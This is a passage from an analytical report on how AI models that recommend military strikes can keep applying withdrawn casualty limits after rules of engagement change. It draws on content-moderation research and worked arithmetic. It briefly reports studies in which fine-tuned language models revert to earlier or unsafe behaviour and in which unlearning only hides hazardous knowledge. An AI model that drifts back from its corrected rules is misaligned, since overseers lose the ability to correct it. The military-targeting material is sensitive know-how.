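*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) also gives a condition under which the rate can be calculated exactly. The formula divides the difference in observed offences by the difference in releases, (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.30, and takes the result as the rate for all defendants. This is right only if the defendants the judges treat differently are, on average, as risky as everyone else. Chen and colleagues consider that condition often implausible and offer the range as the safer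 result.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025, revised 2026) uses the decisions of New York bail judges to show what can and cannot be learned from such data. For a policy of releasing everyone, the data gave an informative range without the monotonicity assumption. The paper also considers a quota that makes the strictest 90 percent of judges release as many people as the most lenient 10 percent. Here the data placed no limit on how often the newly released defendants would offend, because the stricter judges might fill the quota with people whom no judge had ever released. The researchers obtained a useful range only by assuming that the two groups of judges did not disagree too often. They took a plausible rate of disagreement from court panels, where several judges rule on the same case.

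Those panels also allow a test of monotonicity. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) summarises a study by Henrik Sigstad of more than 2,900 panel cases in five legal settings, and presents it as a "green light" for research that relies on randomly assigned judges. Kolesár and colleagues cite the same study as direct evidence against monotonicity. Both readings can be right if judges rank defendants differently but the differences distort the usual estimates only slightly.

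Chen and colleagues tested their approach on 10,459 home loans with known repayment records. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned one to each application at random and hid the outcome wherever the officer refused. Models trained with the range were more accurate than models trained only on accepted loans, and the advantage grew as the officers relied more on information missing from the data. The range also gave more accurate models than the exact formula when the formula's condition held, perhaps because the formula divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate. Because the officers were simulated, the test gives little evidence of how well the method would work with real ones.

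### Whether a new order could serve as the experiment

A change in the rules of engagement is like a change of judge, because officers approve strikes they would have refused a month earlier. The comparison holds less well for the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Randomly assigned judges | The same force before and after an order |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions differ | Yes, if some judges are more lenient | Usually, if officers follow the order |
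| The cases are alike | Yes, because of random assignment | No, if the fighting has moved or staff propose different targets |
| Only the decision affects the outcome | No, if judges also set probation terms | No, if the order also changes warnings, weapons or the enemy's behaviour |
| Somebody approves some cases of every kind | No, if the law bars release for some charges | No, for strikes above the loosest limit |
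| The lenient side approves everything the strict side does | Often doubtful | Plausible for a simple change of limit, but not if the order also restricts some targets |

The enemy's behaviour is the hardest of these to deal with. Kolesár and colleagues note that a policy of releasing more defendants might weaken deterrence and so increase crime directly, which would break the link between the decision and the outcome. In war the reaction can be deliberate. David Deptula, the retired Air Force general, told Defense Daily that if the law forbade every attack certain to kill civilians, enemies would have an incentive to surround themselves with civilians, and that many had. If fighters move into apartment blocks after a commander tightens the rules, the targets from before and after the order are no longer alike.

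Comparing only the weeks around an order, as in the Gaza example, reduces the problem. Another option is to compare two forces over the same dates when only one received new rules. British officers said that ISAF's 2009 directive brought the coalition into line with procedures they already followed. Suppose that approvals for similar compounds fell from 70 to 40 percent in American units and from 45 to 40 percent in British ones. If both forces faced the same changes in the war, subtracting the British decline leaves 25 percentage points that the directive could explain. That assumption is weak because the two forces fought partly in different places against different local commanders.

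Comparing city blocks in Ramadi with different casualty limits would keep the day and the enemy the same. But commanders presumably had a reason for setting higher limits on some blocks, such as heavier fighting, so targets there would differ from those a street away. Comparing officers who take turns on a duty roster would come closer to random assignment, but they usually work under the same rules. That comparison would show differences in personal judgement and the harm from strikes that a stricter colleague would have refused, but it would not isolate the effect of an order.

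An armed force could measure how often officers disagree by giving several of them the same past strike files. The disagreement rate would help to bound what officers might approve under a looser rule, as it did for the New York judges, and measuring it would not require any new strikes. It would not show what would have happened in strikes that every officer had refused.

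## How an old policy can persist after it is revised

A new order binds officers as soon as it takes effect, but a model trained on approvals made under the old order keeps giving the same recommendations until somebody changes the model, its inputs or the software around it. Until then, the old policy persists in the model's output. An officer has to act on that output before it affects a strike, so persistence means that the advice is outdated and does not by itself mean that a force broke its own rules.

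No public source documents an old policy persisting in a targeting system after it was revised. The evidence in this section comes from advertising, content moderation and chatbots, and the rest of the section is arithmetic on the worked example.

### Before anyone retrains the model

In the worked example, 8,000 decisions came from a period when the limit was 20 expected civilian deaths. A model trained only on those decisions would keep recommending strikes with 15 expected deaths after the limit fell to 5.

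To correct this, developers have to collect decisions made under the new rule or relabel old ones, then retrain, test and reinstall the model, all of which takes time. When the Israeli military changed its rules for Gaza three times in four days, a developer would probably still have been preparing for one order when the next arrived. A separate check that applied the current limit to the model's output would block outdated recommendations, provided somebody kept it up to date.

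### Retraining on old and new labels together

Developers may want to keep the old log when they retrain, because it is large and most of it is still right. In the worked example, 7,200 of the 10,000 old labels agree with the new limit of 5. Most of the labels that disagree are in the band from 6 to 20 expected deaths, where the log holds 2,400 approvals and 600 refusals.

Suppose that *n* new nominations arrive with the same mix of expected harm, and that officers apply the new limit to all of them. Thirty percent fall in that band and become refusals, so after retraining its score is

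2,400 / (3,000 + 0.3*n*).

| New nominations under the limit of 5 | Score for 1 to 5 deaths (should be approved) | Score for 6 to 20 deaths (should be refused) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 3,000 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 6,000 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 12,000 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Even if the developer retrains the model every night, with a decision cut-off of 0.5 it keeps recommending strikes in the higher band for about 6,000 new nominations, and recommends about 1,800 strikes above the limit in that time. At a hypothetical 100 nominations a day, this takes two months. By comparison, the Israeli order of 5 November 2023 came 26 days after the previous one.

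New labels accumulate sooner in a faster war, but if the pace was the same under the loose policy, there are also more old approvals to outweigh. The band must contain as many refusals as approvals, so the number of new refusals required is the old approvals minus the old refusals, here 2,400 − 600 = 1,800.

A developer who knew the new limit could correct the model much earlier. After 1,000 new nominations, the two middle bands have separated, and a cut-off of 0.77 would reproduce the limit exactly, though applying the limit directly would be simpler.

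The calculation also depends on planners continuing to submit strikes they know officers will refuse. If they submit only a tenth as many, the 1,800 refusals take ten times as long to accumulate. If they submit none, the score stays at 0.8 however often the developer retrains.

Software can cut off its own supply of new labels in a similar way. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* tested a method that could request new labels but was designed to stop when the labels left in its budget would not change its choice. When the correct labels abruptly reversed in one experiment, the method's accumulated record was so one-sided that it requested no new labels and kept its old choice. A variant that reserved some labels for periodic checks returned to the best choice within ten batches in 92 percent of simulated runs with an abrupt change and 80 percent of runs with a gradual one. The changes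 were artificial and the method was choosing among fixed predictors, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast a retrained targeting model would recover. But a force that asked officers to review only the cases where the model was unsure could make the same mistake, because a model can be confident about a rule that no longer applies.

### When officers follow the old model's advice

So far officers have applied the new limit every time. If they instead accept some of the model's outdated recommendations without checking them against the new order, the log records each one as a new approval.

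| Share of outdated recommendations that officers accept | New nominations needed before the score falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 6,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 |
| 40% | 30,000 |
| 50% or more | It never does |

These approvals are dated after the new order, so a developer who discarded every label from before the order would still be training on the old rule.

Whether officers would do this depends on the rule. Anyone can compare an estimate of 15 deaths with a limit of 5, especially if the system displays the limit. A rule about how much evidence is needed to identify a target is harder to check at a glance. The army targeter whom Manson described clicking "accept, accept, accept" was confirming potential targets, which is the step where a stricter standard of evidence would have to take effect.

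Approved referrals can also keep the score high even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose officers refer each strike above the limit of 5, the higher authority approves 60 percent of them, and the log records the final outcome. Then 60 percent of the new labels in the band from 6 to 20 are approvals, so the score drifts down from 0.8 towards 0.6 and never reaches 0.5.

A British visa tool is a civilian example of the alleged feedback. The Home Office used software that rated applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality, and officials gave red cases more scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court, arguing that refusing applicants from a country raised that country's risk rating, which led to more refusals. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court had ruled and without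 accepting the allegations. The alleged loop concerns nationality rather than a withdrawn rule, but it shows how past decisions can influence new ones through a rating that officials see, even if nobody retrains a model.

### Tencent's advertising rules

The most direct measurements of outdated labels come from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which checks advertisements against its policies. In *ARGUS*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when the company added five restrictions. One bans advertisements for school tutoring that exploit parents' anxiety about exams, and another bans advertisements that suggest physical flaws hinder success in life. Reviewers had marked many older advertisements as compliant before these restrictions existed.

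The dataset held about 680,000 examples, of which about 168,000 broke the older policies, 32,700 broke the new ones and 480,000 were compliant. The researchers trained the same model in several ways and measured recall, the share of violations that a model catches, and precision, the share of the examples it flags that are violations.

| Training | Recall, old policies | Precision, new policies | Recall, new policies |
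|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.482 | 0.377 | 0.541 |
| Old labels only | 0.858 | 0.374 | 0.443 |
| New labels only | 0.432 | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| New labels plus about 40% of the old data | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.733 |
| ARGUS | 0.841 | 0.795 | 0.836 |

The model trained only on old labels caught fewer violations of the new policies than the same model with no training on advertisements. This is probably because its training data included advertisements of the newly banned kinds labeled as compliant. The result suggests that outdated labels can train a model to give the wrong answer, not just leave a gap in its knowledge.

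Training on the new labels alone fixed that, but recall on the old policies fell to 0.432, about half of what the old-data model achieved. Machine learning researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on new material overwrites what a model learned before. Mixing in some of the old data restored most of the lost recall, but the model then did slightly worse on the new policies. A standard technique that discourages changes to the parameters most important for the old task gave similar results.

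ARGUS is a procedure for relabelling the old data, and it has three stages:

1. The model trains on the new labels and about 40 percent of the old data, which gives it a rough grasp of the new policies.
2. For old advertisements, the model acts as a prosecutor and argues that the advertisement breaks a new policy. A second model argues for the defence. A third acts as umpire, looks up the relevant policy text and some correctly labelled examples, and decides. Further training rewards the first model for matching the umpire's label and reasoning.
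3. The procedure picks out advertisements that the model calls compliant but to which it gives a fairly high probability of a violation. The debate runs again on these, with the model adding its own reasons for doubt.

The second stage raised recall on the new policies from 0.733 to 0.792, and the third raised it to 0.836. Removing the defence lowered precision from 0.795 to 0.684, because the procedure flagged too many compliant advertisements, and removing the prosecution lowered recall to 0.695. In a live trial on a small share of Tencent's traffic, human checkers found that the proportion of violations getting through fell from 1.42 to 0.92 percent, while false positives also fell slightly.

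Tencent staff and their academic partners designed and tested ARGUS. They also ran it on a public collection of 12,000 Chinese internet memes, treating one category of harmful meme as a new policy. ARGUS caught 48 percent of the new category, compared with 15 percent for the model trained on old data, so it again did better but still missed more than half of the violations.

Tencent's older policies stayed in force, so forgetting them had no benefit. But when a commander lowers the limit from 20 to 5, some old strike approvals become wrong, while old refusals to bomb a working hospital are still correct. If a developer trained only on the few decisions made since the order, the model could apply the new limit but lose much of what the old log contained about protected places.

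A debate between models would add nothing where the rule is a number, because software could compare each recorded estimate with 5 and change the 2,400 outdated approvals to refusals. Changing the 400 refusals of strikes with 1 to 5 expected deaths to approvals is riskier, because an officer may have had another reason to refuse. A procedure like ARGUS would be most useful for rules that need judgement, but for those rules the umpire would issue approvals that no officer ever gave.

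### What fine-tuning removes and what it leaves

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on a smaller set of examples. It costs less than training a new model, so a developer might use it to teach a model new rules of engagement. The research on whether the old behaviour persists is mostly about language models, and the findings are mixed.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models tend to return to whatever they learned from the most data. It treats training as compression, in which a model has limited capacity to encode several datasets. In this theory, a small disturbance damages the fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to its size, so the fit to the smaller dataset worsens most. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as safe answers,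 and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the desired examples began with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off near the models' original behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more original training data.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar return to earlier behaviour. After fine-tuning on insecure code, a safety-trained model assigned a harmful answer about the same high probability as it had before safety training. The comparison covers only one answer, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

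A targeting model could keep following an old policy if its developers trained it for years on approvals from a loose period and then fine-tuned it on a few hundred decisions made under stricter rules. Later training for another purpose, such as adapting the model to a new sensor, might weaken the effect of this smaller dataset. The choice of examples for that training would matter too. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the training examples most at odds with a model's current answers do the most to return it to its earlier behavior. For a model corrected to a limit of 5 expected deaths, an archived approval of a strike with 20 would be such an example.

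Fine-tuned behaviour often disappears quickly, which is evidence against persistence. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models towards one behaviour and then towards its opposite. A few steps of the second training returned a model to its starting point, however long the first had lasted. This held for both harmful and safe behaviour. The result suggests that developers could easily remove a loose policy that a model had learned only through fine-tuning.

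In a third stage of the experiment, the researchers took models that had returned to roughly the same starting score and repeated the first training. Those that had originally trained longer relearned faster, so they had kept some trace of that training that did not show in their scores. If the same holds for strike approvals, a corrected model could pass every test and still relearn the old limit from a small batch of old approvals left in the data. Huang and colleagues used models of up to about eight billion parameters and limited data, and they say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale.

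*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) comes closest to testing a change of rules. The eBay researchers asked two language models to decide whether to remove or allow health claims and social media posts, without giving them a policy. They then gave the models a looser or stricter policy and measured how often the models kept original decisions that, by the researchers' count, conflicted with it. In a further test, they fine-tuned the models on examples labelled under the new policy.

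| Material and model | Looser policy, instructions only | Looser policy, fine-tuned | Stricter policy, instructions only | Stricter policy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health claims, Llama | 31% | 67% | 90% | 55% |
| Health claims, Mistral | 20% | 41% | 33% | 51% |
| Hate speech, Llama | 49% | 39% | 52% | 79% |
| Hate speech, Mistral | 27% | 36% | 42% | 88% |

Fine-tuning reduced the share of surviving decisions in only two of the eight comparisons. But the figures for the stricter policies overstate the problem, because they count every case the model had allowed as one it should now remove, even though those policies still permitted true health claims and inoffensive posts. In the hate speech test with the fine-tuned Llama model, 99 of the 127 supposed conflicts were inoffensive posts that the model correctly continued to allow. It removed 22 of the other 28. In three of the four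 fine-tuning runs on health claims, the researchers also ran out of examples after collecting about a third of the planned number, and for the looser policy most of those examples were labeled for removal.

The old policy still persists to some degree after these corrections. When instructed to apply the stricter health policy, Llama removed only 17 percent of the false claims it had previously allowed, while Mistral removed 83 percent. A force that put a new order into a language model's instructions could not assume that the model would follow it, and success with one model would be weak evidence that another would comply.

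Barreto and colleagues also estimated how much the new training examples had influenced each decision. In six of the eight fine-tuned conditions, low influence predicted well which old decisions survived. This fits the worked example, where the old score persists in the band that gets no new labels.

For a small model that predicts approvals from a few recorded facts, the averaging calculation is probably a better guide than any of these experiments. The language model results are more relevant to planning tools and systems that read strike files as text.

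### Old approvals as inputs and target lists

Even if a developer discards every old label and trains a new model from scratch, the old policy can still influence the model through its inputs. These might include whether an officer had approved a strike on the same site before, or how closely a person or building resembles past approved targets. When a commander tightens the rules, these inputs still reflect what the earlier rules allowed.

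Averages of past decisions reflect a new order only gradually. If an input is the approval rate for a type of target over the past twelve months, and proposals arrive at a steady rate, three quarters of the decisions in that average still predate a new order three months after it is issued. The model may learn to give the input less weight once officers have refused enough of the targets whose scores it raises, but until then the input pushes scores towards the old rule.

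An old policy can persist in a target list even when no model is involved. Suppose that in October 2023 Israeli staff had listed a low-ranking fighter's home as an approved target, with 15 civilians at risk, and the list recorded only the approval. An officer who opened it a month later would not see that the strike now needed special permission. Software that matched aircraft to listed targets would miss this too, even if it had been trained recently.

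Language models used in planning can retrieve old approvals from the documents they search. If a user asks such a model how staff handled similar targets, the closest matches might be strikes approved under a withdrawn limit. Replacing the old order in the files would not help unless someone also removed or marked the decisions made under it.

### Tests that favour the outdated model

Developers usually decide whether a new version of a model is better by testing it on past cases with known answers. If those answers are approvals made under the old policy, the test gives higher scores to models that follow that policy.

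Suppose a developer tests two models on the 10,000 old decisions in the worked example. One is the pooled model, which recommends every strike with up to 20 expected deaths. The other applies the new limit of 5 perfectly.

| Model | Agreement with the old decisions | Agreement with the correct answers under the limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90% | 70% |
| Model that applies the new limit | 72% | 100% |

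A developer who saw only the first column would reject the corrected model. The same test could also mislead a developer into favouring the version closest to the old rule when choosing between training methods or deciding when to stop training.

Tencent's results show a mild version of this. The old-data model had the highest precision and recall on the old policies, and ARGUS scored slightly lower. That comparison was reasonable because the old policies still applied. After a change in a casualty limit, the old test answers would also be wrong, and a corrected model's drop in score would partly measure how well the correction had worked.

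### When the old policy was the stricter one

A restrained policy can persist in the same way. Suppose a log holds 8,000 decisions under a limit of 0 and the commander raises the limit to 20. The log contains 4,000 refusals of strikes with 1 to 20 expected deaths, so with the same mix of nominations the model would need 8,000 new decisions before its score for such strikes reached 0.5. Similarly, in content moderation, when Barreto and colleagues instructed Llama to apply the looser hate speech policy, it still removed a third of the merely offensive posts it had removed before, although the new policy allowed them.

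If the model filters what officers see, an outdated strict rule could persist longer than an outdated loose one. A model trained under a looser rule proposes strikes that are now forbidden, and officers can refuse them, which supplies labels that correct the model. But if the old rule was stricter, the model hides strikes that are now permitted, so nobody approves them and the log gains no evidence that the rule has changed. However, commanders who have just loosened the rules are likely to notice that the software is proposing few strikes, and staff can still submit targets by hand.

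If the old rules were looser than the current ones, the model may contribute to civilian deaths that the commander has decided not to accept. If they were stricter, it may cause the force to miss an attack that the commander wanted to make, or lead staff to ignore the software altogether, even when it is right.

### Whether any targeting system has done this

Nobody has publicly shown that a targeting system applied a withdrawn rule. The closest documented case is the school in Minab, where US forces acted on an outdated description of a building. To prove that an old rule had persisted, an outsider would need the date and text of the order that changed it, the dates of the model's training data, and later recommendations that exceeded the order's limits. Militaries classify most of this. Strike records alone would not be enough, because a higher commander may have granted an exception for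 a strike above the usual limit.

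## Ways to make a model follow the rule now in force

A developer can stop an old policy from affecting strikes without erasing it from the model. It may be easier to stop asking the model whether a strike is permitted, to give it the current rule with every case, or to edit the past decisions it consults. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from content moderation, where companies revise their rules often and researchers can publish their data. Strike decisions are fewer and secret, and competent officers can disagree about the right answer, so a remedy may work less well in targeting than in a published test.

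### Estimate the facts and check the limit separately

In this design the model estimates facts, such as whether a building is a command post and how many civilians a strike would probably kill, instead of predicting approval. Ordinary software then compares the estimated civilian deaths with the limit in force. When a commander lowers the limit from 20 to 5, someone changes one number in that software, and the model doesn't need retraining. In the worked example, the check would pass the 6,000 nominations with up to 5 expected deaths and stop the rest from the first hour of the new order.

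Computer security staff already write access rules in a form that software can enforce, a practice called policy as code. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes two research systems that apply it to AI agents. One restricts which tools an agent may use based on the user's request. The other turns a written security policy into a tree of conditions and checks the agent against it while the agent runs.

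A check on strikes would have to do more than compare two numbers. The Israeli order of 5 November 2023, for example, also depended on the target's rank and whether he threatened troops. Software could apply that rule, but a person or a model would first have to judge the rank and the threat. The output should also name who may decide, because a plain yes or no would treat strikes that need referral as banned. Some rules suit software better than any trained model. A model that scores strikes one at a time cannot learn a cap like Israel's short-lived daily limit of 500 endangered civilians, but software can easily keep a running count.

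If its table of limits is out of date, the check applies the old rule to every strike without warning. In Ramadi, where permissions covered single blocks for a few hours, staff would have had to update the table constantly. A safer design would give each permission an expiry time and refer strikes to a higher authority when no valid entry exists.

Any error in the estimate also carries over into the check. An order that gives only a number leaves open which measure of the toll to compare with it. Suppose a house is empty nine nights in ten and holds 40 people on the tenth, and a strike would kill everyone inside. If nobody knows which night it is, the expected toll is 4, so the strike passes a limit of 5 even though it has a one-in-ten chance of killing 40 people.

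Commanders may still want a model that ranks targets by how worthwhile officers have found them. One way to build it is to train only on strikes that the rules of the time permitted. In the version of the worked example where officers approved 60 percent of permitted strikes, the log holds 8,000 such cases, and the model gives a score of 0.6 at every level of harm up to 20 deaths. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a separate check at 5 expected deaths, the system recommends the correct 6,000 nominations, whereas the pooled model recommended only the 4,000 with no expected deaths. To select the 8,000 cases, however, the developer has to know which limit applied to each one.

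### Record the rule and the reason with each decision

Much of the difficulty in the earlier examples came from missing columns in the log. The fields below would let a developer sort old decisions after a new order is issued.

| Field | Use after the rules change |
|---|---|
| The order and limit in force | Finds the decisions that the new order affects |
| The estimate the officer saw | Allows a comparison with the new limit |
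| Who decided, and any referral | Separates a granted exception from an ordinary approval |
| The reason for a refusal | Separates unlawful strikes from those that policy or a shortage of munitions ruled out |
| The software's recommendation, if the officer saw one | Finds approvals that may only repeat the model's advice |

With these fields, the developer in the worked example could mark the 2,400 outdated approvals as strikes that now need higher authority, and change the 400 outdated refusals to approvals only where the old limit was the reason for the refusal.

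Recording the reason for a label at the time is probably much less work than reconstructing it later. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper by Spotify staff on content moderation, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note that companies often find it impractical to relabel existing data when their guidelines change.

The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu has tested a system built on records of this kind, described in *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each stored case has the original post, a structured description, the label and the moderator's reasoning. Twenty moderators labelled posts in five rounds. Reviewers rechecked a random tenth of each round without seeing the earlier labels, and the team redid the labels if agreement was 95 percent or lower. Decisions made in live operation go into a separate store and can enter the library only after people have checked a sample against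 the current policy and agreed with at least 95 percent of the sampled decisions.

An armed force could use the same waiting period to catch approvals that officers gave because outdated software had suggested them. But a batch can reach 95 percent agreement even if its errors are concentrated in one kind of strike. Suppose a batch of 1,000 decisions contains 40 outdated approvals, all for strikes with 6 to 20 expected deaths. Agreement would be about 96 percent, so the batch would probably pass. If 300 of the decisions fall in that range, 13 percent of their labels would be wrong. Reviewers would do better to draw extra samples from the cases that the latest order affected.

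Records also depend on the people who fill them in. A busy officer may pick the first reason on a menu, and a controller who gives a spoken estimate under fire may record nothing. A contractor with access to the strike log may also lack clearance to read the rules. A code for each order would let the contractor sort decisions by period, but someone who could read the orders would have to relabel the decisions.

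### Train the model to read the rule

A policy-conditioned model receives the current rule along with each case. Chakrabarti and colleagues built one for content moderation, called CoPE, by fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter language model. Their method, contradictory example training, shows the model the same post many times with different policies and different correct labels. A post might break a broad policy on hate speech but comply with a narrow one that bans only threats against a few groups. The model cannot succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like, so it has to use the text of the policy.

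For each of seven subjects, the researchers wrote a moderate policy and then four more, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one protected group, which produced roughly 15 to 25 policies per subject. To remove ambiguity, they had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, and a labelling tool based on GPT-4 applied both wordings to the same posts. People reviewed the posts whose two labels differed, revised the policy and repeated the process until agreement exceeded 0.9.

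That figure is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, so a perfect score is 100. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on posts and policy versions that they had kept out of training.

| Material | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech, independent dataset | 84 | 84 | 74 |
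| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

CoPE matched or beat a much larger model on all six sets, though its developers made most of the test data. The developers cannot tell whether harassment is harder to judge or their data for it was inconsistent. People checked only the posts that got different labels under the two wordings, so any mistake the labelling tool made under both probably ended up in the reference labels.

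The result is relevant to the worked example, where no officer had ever applied a limit of 5. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a model trained on permissive and strict extremes can apply any policy between them, and the tests on unseen versions support this for policies similar to those used in training. A developer could create similar data for a casualty limit by relabelling each strike under limits of 0, 1, 2 and so on. But the model would then only be learning to compare two numbers, which a line of code does without error, whereas CoPE missed 7 percent of violations on hate speech.

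The method would be more useful for rules that software can't express, such as how much evidence an officer needs to identify a target, but the evidence that it works is weakest for those rules. CoPE's policies had to be clear enough for independent readers to agree, with an F1 score of at least 0.9. Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately left out criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what an author intended, but rules of engagement often depend on whether intelligence is true and whether a person shows hostile intent.

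A war log would not supply the contradictory labels either. Officers would have to decide old files again, as in the panel described earlier, under several versions of the rule. With 1,000 files, five versions and ten minutes per decision, that is about 830 hours of work. Even if nobody trained a model on the results, the commander would learn that the order was unclear if officers disagreed under the same wording.

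### Put the order in the prompt

Developers can also skip the special training and put the policy into the prompt, the text a language model receives with each request. Palla and colleagues call this "policy-as-prompt". It needs no labelled training data, and staff can change the policy by editing the prompt.

The main weakness of putting the rules in a prompt is that the model can be sensitive to things that should not matter. Palla and colleagues cite studies in which models gave different results when paragraphs were changed to bullet points, or when capitalization or spacing changed. Performance can also fall as the text gets longer or when the relevant passage moves. They point out that thousands of labelled examples tend to smooth out individual mistakes, whereas a prompt has to convey the whole policy by itself. Often the only way to check that it does is to compare the model's decisions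 with human ones, so a force that adopted this method to avoid collecting new labels would still need some for testing. Rules of engagement would be hard to put in a prompt because a unit's instructions are spread over several documents from several headquarters.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared written rules with past decisions as guidance for the same models. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave the models either the platform's policy, in increasing detail, or ten past decisions for each type of violation. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60 with rules and 0.59 with examples, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only about 27 of those posts broke the rules, so the 0.01 difference is too small to be meaningful. Examples cost about three times as much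 to run on the commercial models and made one open model more than six times slower.

Detailed rules mattered more than general principles. Adding them roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged, bringing it closer to the number that humans flagged. Past decisions helped most when they were typical of their category. Choosing the decisions most similar to the post under review made models flag too many posts.

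Majumdar and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta had tuned to its own fixed list of harms. It scored 0.14 on the random posts without Bluesky's policy and 0.24 with it. The general model Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. This suggests that a developer who trains a model on approvals from one policy period may struggle to correct it later with a written order. Training on several policies does not guarantee success either. Shieldstral, a safety model designed to accept different policies, flagged 34 percent of the random posts when under 3 percent were violations.

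The study did not test what happens when the policy changes. The nearest evidence is the eBay experiment in the last section, where one model mostly kept its old decisions after receiving a stricter policy and another mostly changed them.

### Keep past decisions in a library that staff can edit

Xiaohongshu's system, CaseLaw, uses past decisions without training a model on their labels. It works in five steps:

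1. A model called NoteCap, trained on 100,000 annotated posts, turns a new post into a structured description with key quotations, the main claim, the topic and the type of expression.
2. A second model converts the description into a list of numbers, so that similar posts have similar lists.
3. The system retrieves the 16 most similar past cases from its library.
4. Each case votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity varies by case and is higher for cases whose risk is only implied.
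5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, a person decides.

When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected cases and edit their labels, and the two models stay as they are.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. New exemptions, such as one for posts that only explain the law, then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table shows precision and recall in percent, averaged over the four levels.

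| Method | Precision, old policy | Precision, new policy | Recall, old policy | Recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also retrieves examples | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Language model with a fixed set of examples | 64.9 | 54.1 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Language model with the policy only | 49.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 |

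CaseLaw lost less than two points, and the fine-tuned model lost more than ten. That gap probably exaggerates CaseLaw's advantage over retraining. A model that nobody updated would keep its old accuracy on the 80 percent of posts whose labels stayed the same and get nearly all the others wrong. If its accuracy had been 77 percent, it would fall to about 62 percent (0.8 × 77), plus a little for posts it got right by chance. The fine-tuned model's 65 percent and Class-RAG's 66 are both close to that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that editing the library works and that an outdated model does badly, but little evidence of how a model retrained on the revised labels would compare.

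A library of past cases would work poorly for a numerical casualty limit. The descriptions of a strike with 5 expected deaths and one with 6 would be almost identical, so the same cases would determine the answer for both. Past cases suit questions that need judgement, such as whether a pattern of movement is enough to identify a fighter. A separate check could apply the casualty limit.

Dataset size is a further obstacle. CaseLaw's average F1 score was 83.8 with 40,000 cases, 72.3 with 5,000 and 64.0 with 1,000. The score also fell, to 76.5, when the most common label had four times as many cases as the rarest, and recall for the worst-performing label fell from 76.6 to 63.7. In the worked example, approvals outnumber refusals four to one, and refusals are the cases a commander would least want the system to miss.

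Lu and colleagues tested exemptions that only lowered the risk labels, so their experiment covers a loosened policy. In targeting, a tightened policy may be easier to handle, because the approvals that an order withdraws are already in the library, where staff can find and change them. After a loosening, the library may have few cases to change, because staff under the old rule did not propose strikes they expected a commander to refuse.

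Any affected case that the search misses still votes under the old rule. A few such cases among 16 would be outvoted, but a group of similar approvals that was missed could outvote the rest. Staff could at least find out why, because the library, unlike a trained model's parameters, shows which cases voted and the reasoning behind each.

### Remove the old labels

To remove the old policy, a developer can delete the outdated labels and train a new model from scratch. In the worked example, deleting the 2,800 labels that conflict with the limit of 5 leaves 7,200. Every remaining case with up to 5 expected deaths is an approval and every other case is a refusal, so the new model would apply the limit exactly.

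Deleting a whole policy period is simpler but works much worse. If the developer removed all 8,000 decisions made under the limit of 20, the remaining 2,000 would come from the period with a limit of 0. The retrained model would follow that limit, which has also been withdrawn, and refuse the 2,000 nominations with 1 to 5 expected deaths that the new order allows. Selective deletion requires the limit, the estimate and the reason for each decision. A developer who has those could correct most of the labels instead, as Tencent's ARGUS procedure did for advertisements.

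Retraining a small model that predicts approvals might take minutes. Retraining a large language model can be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a trained model forget selected data, called machine unlearning. Current methods are unreliable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that further training on a small amount of data can quickly restore supposedly forgotten knowledge. This survey relies partly on an evaluation by Łucki and colleagues, who attacked models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. They concluded that unlearning was no more robust than ordinary safety training and that both mainly hide knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which models revealed supposedly forgotten material after researchers reworded or translated a question.

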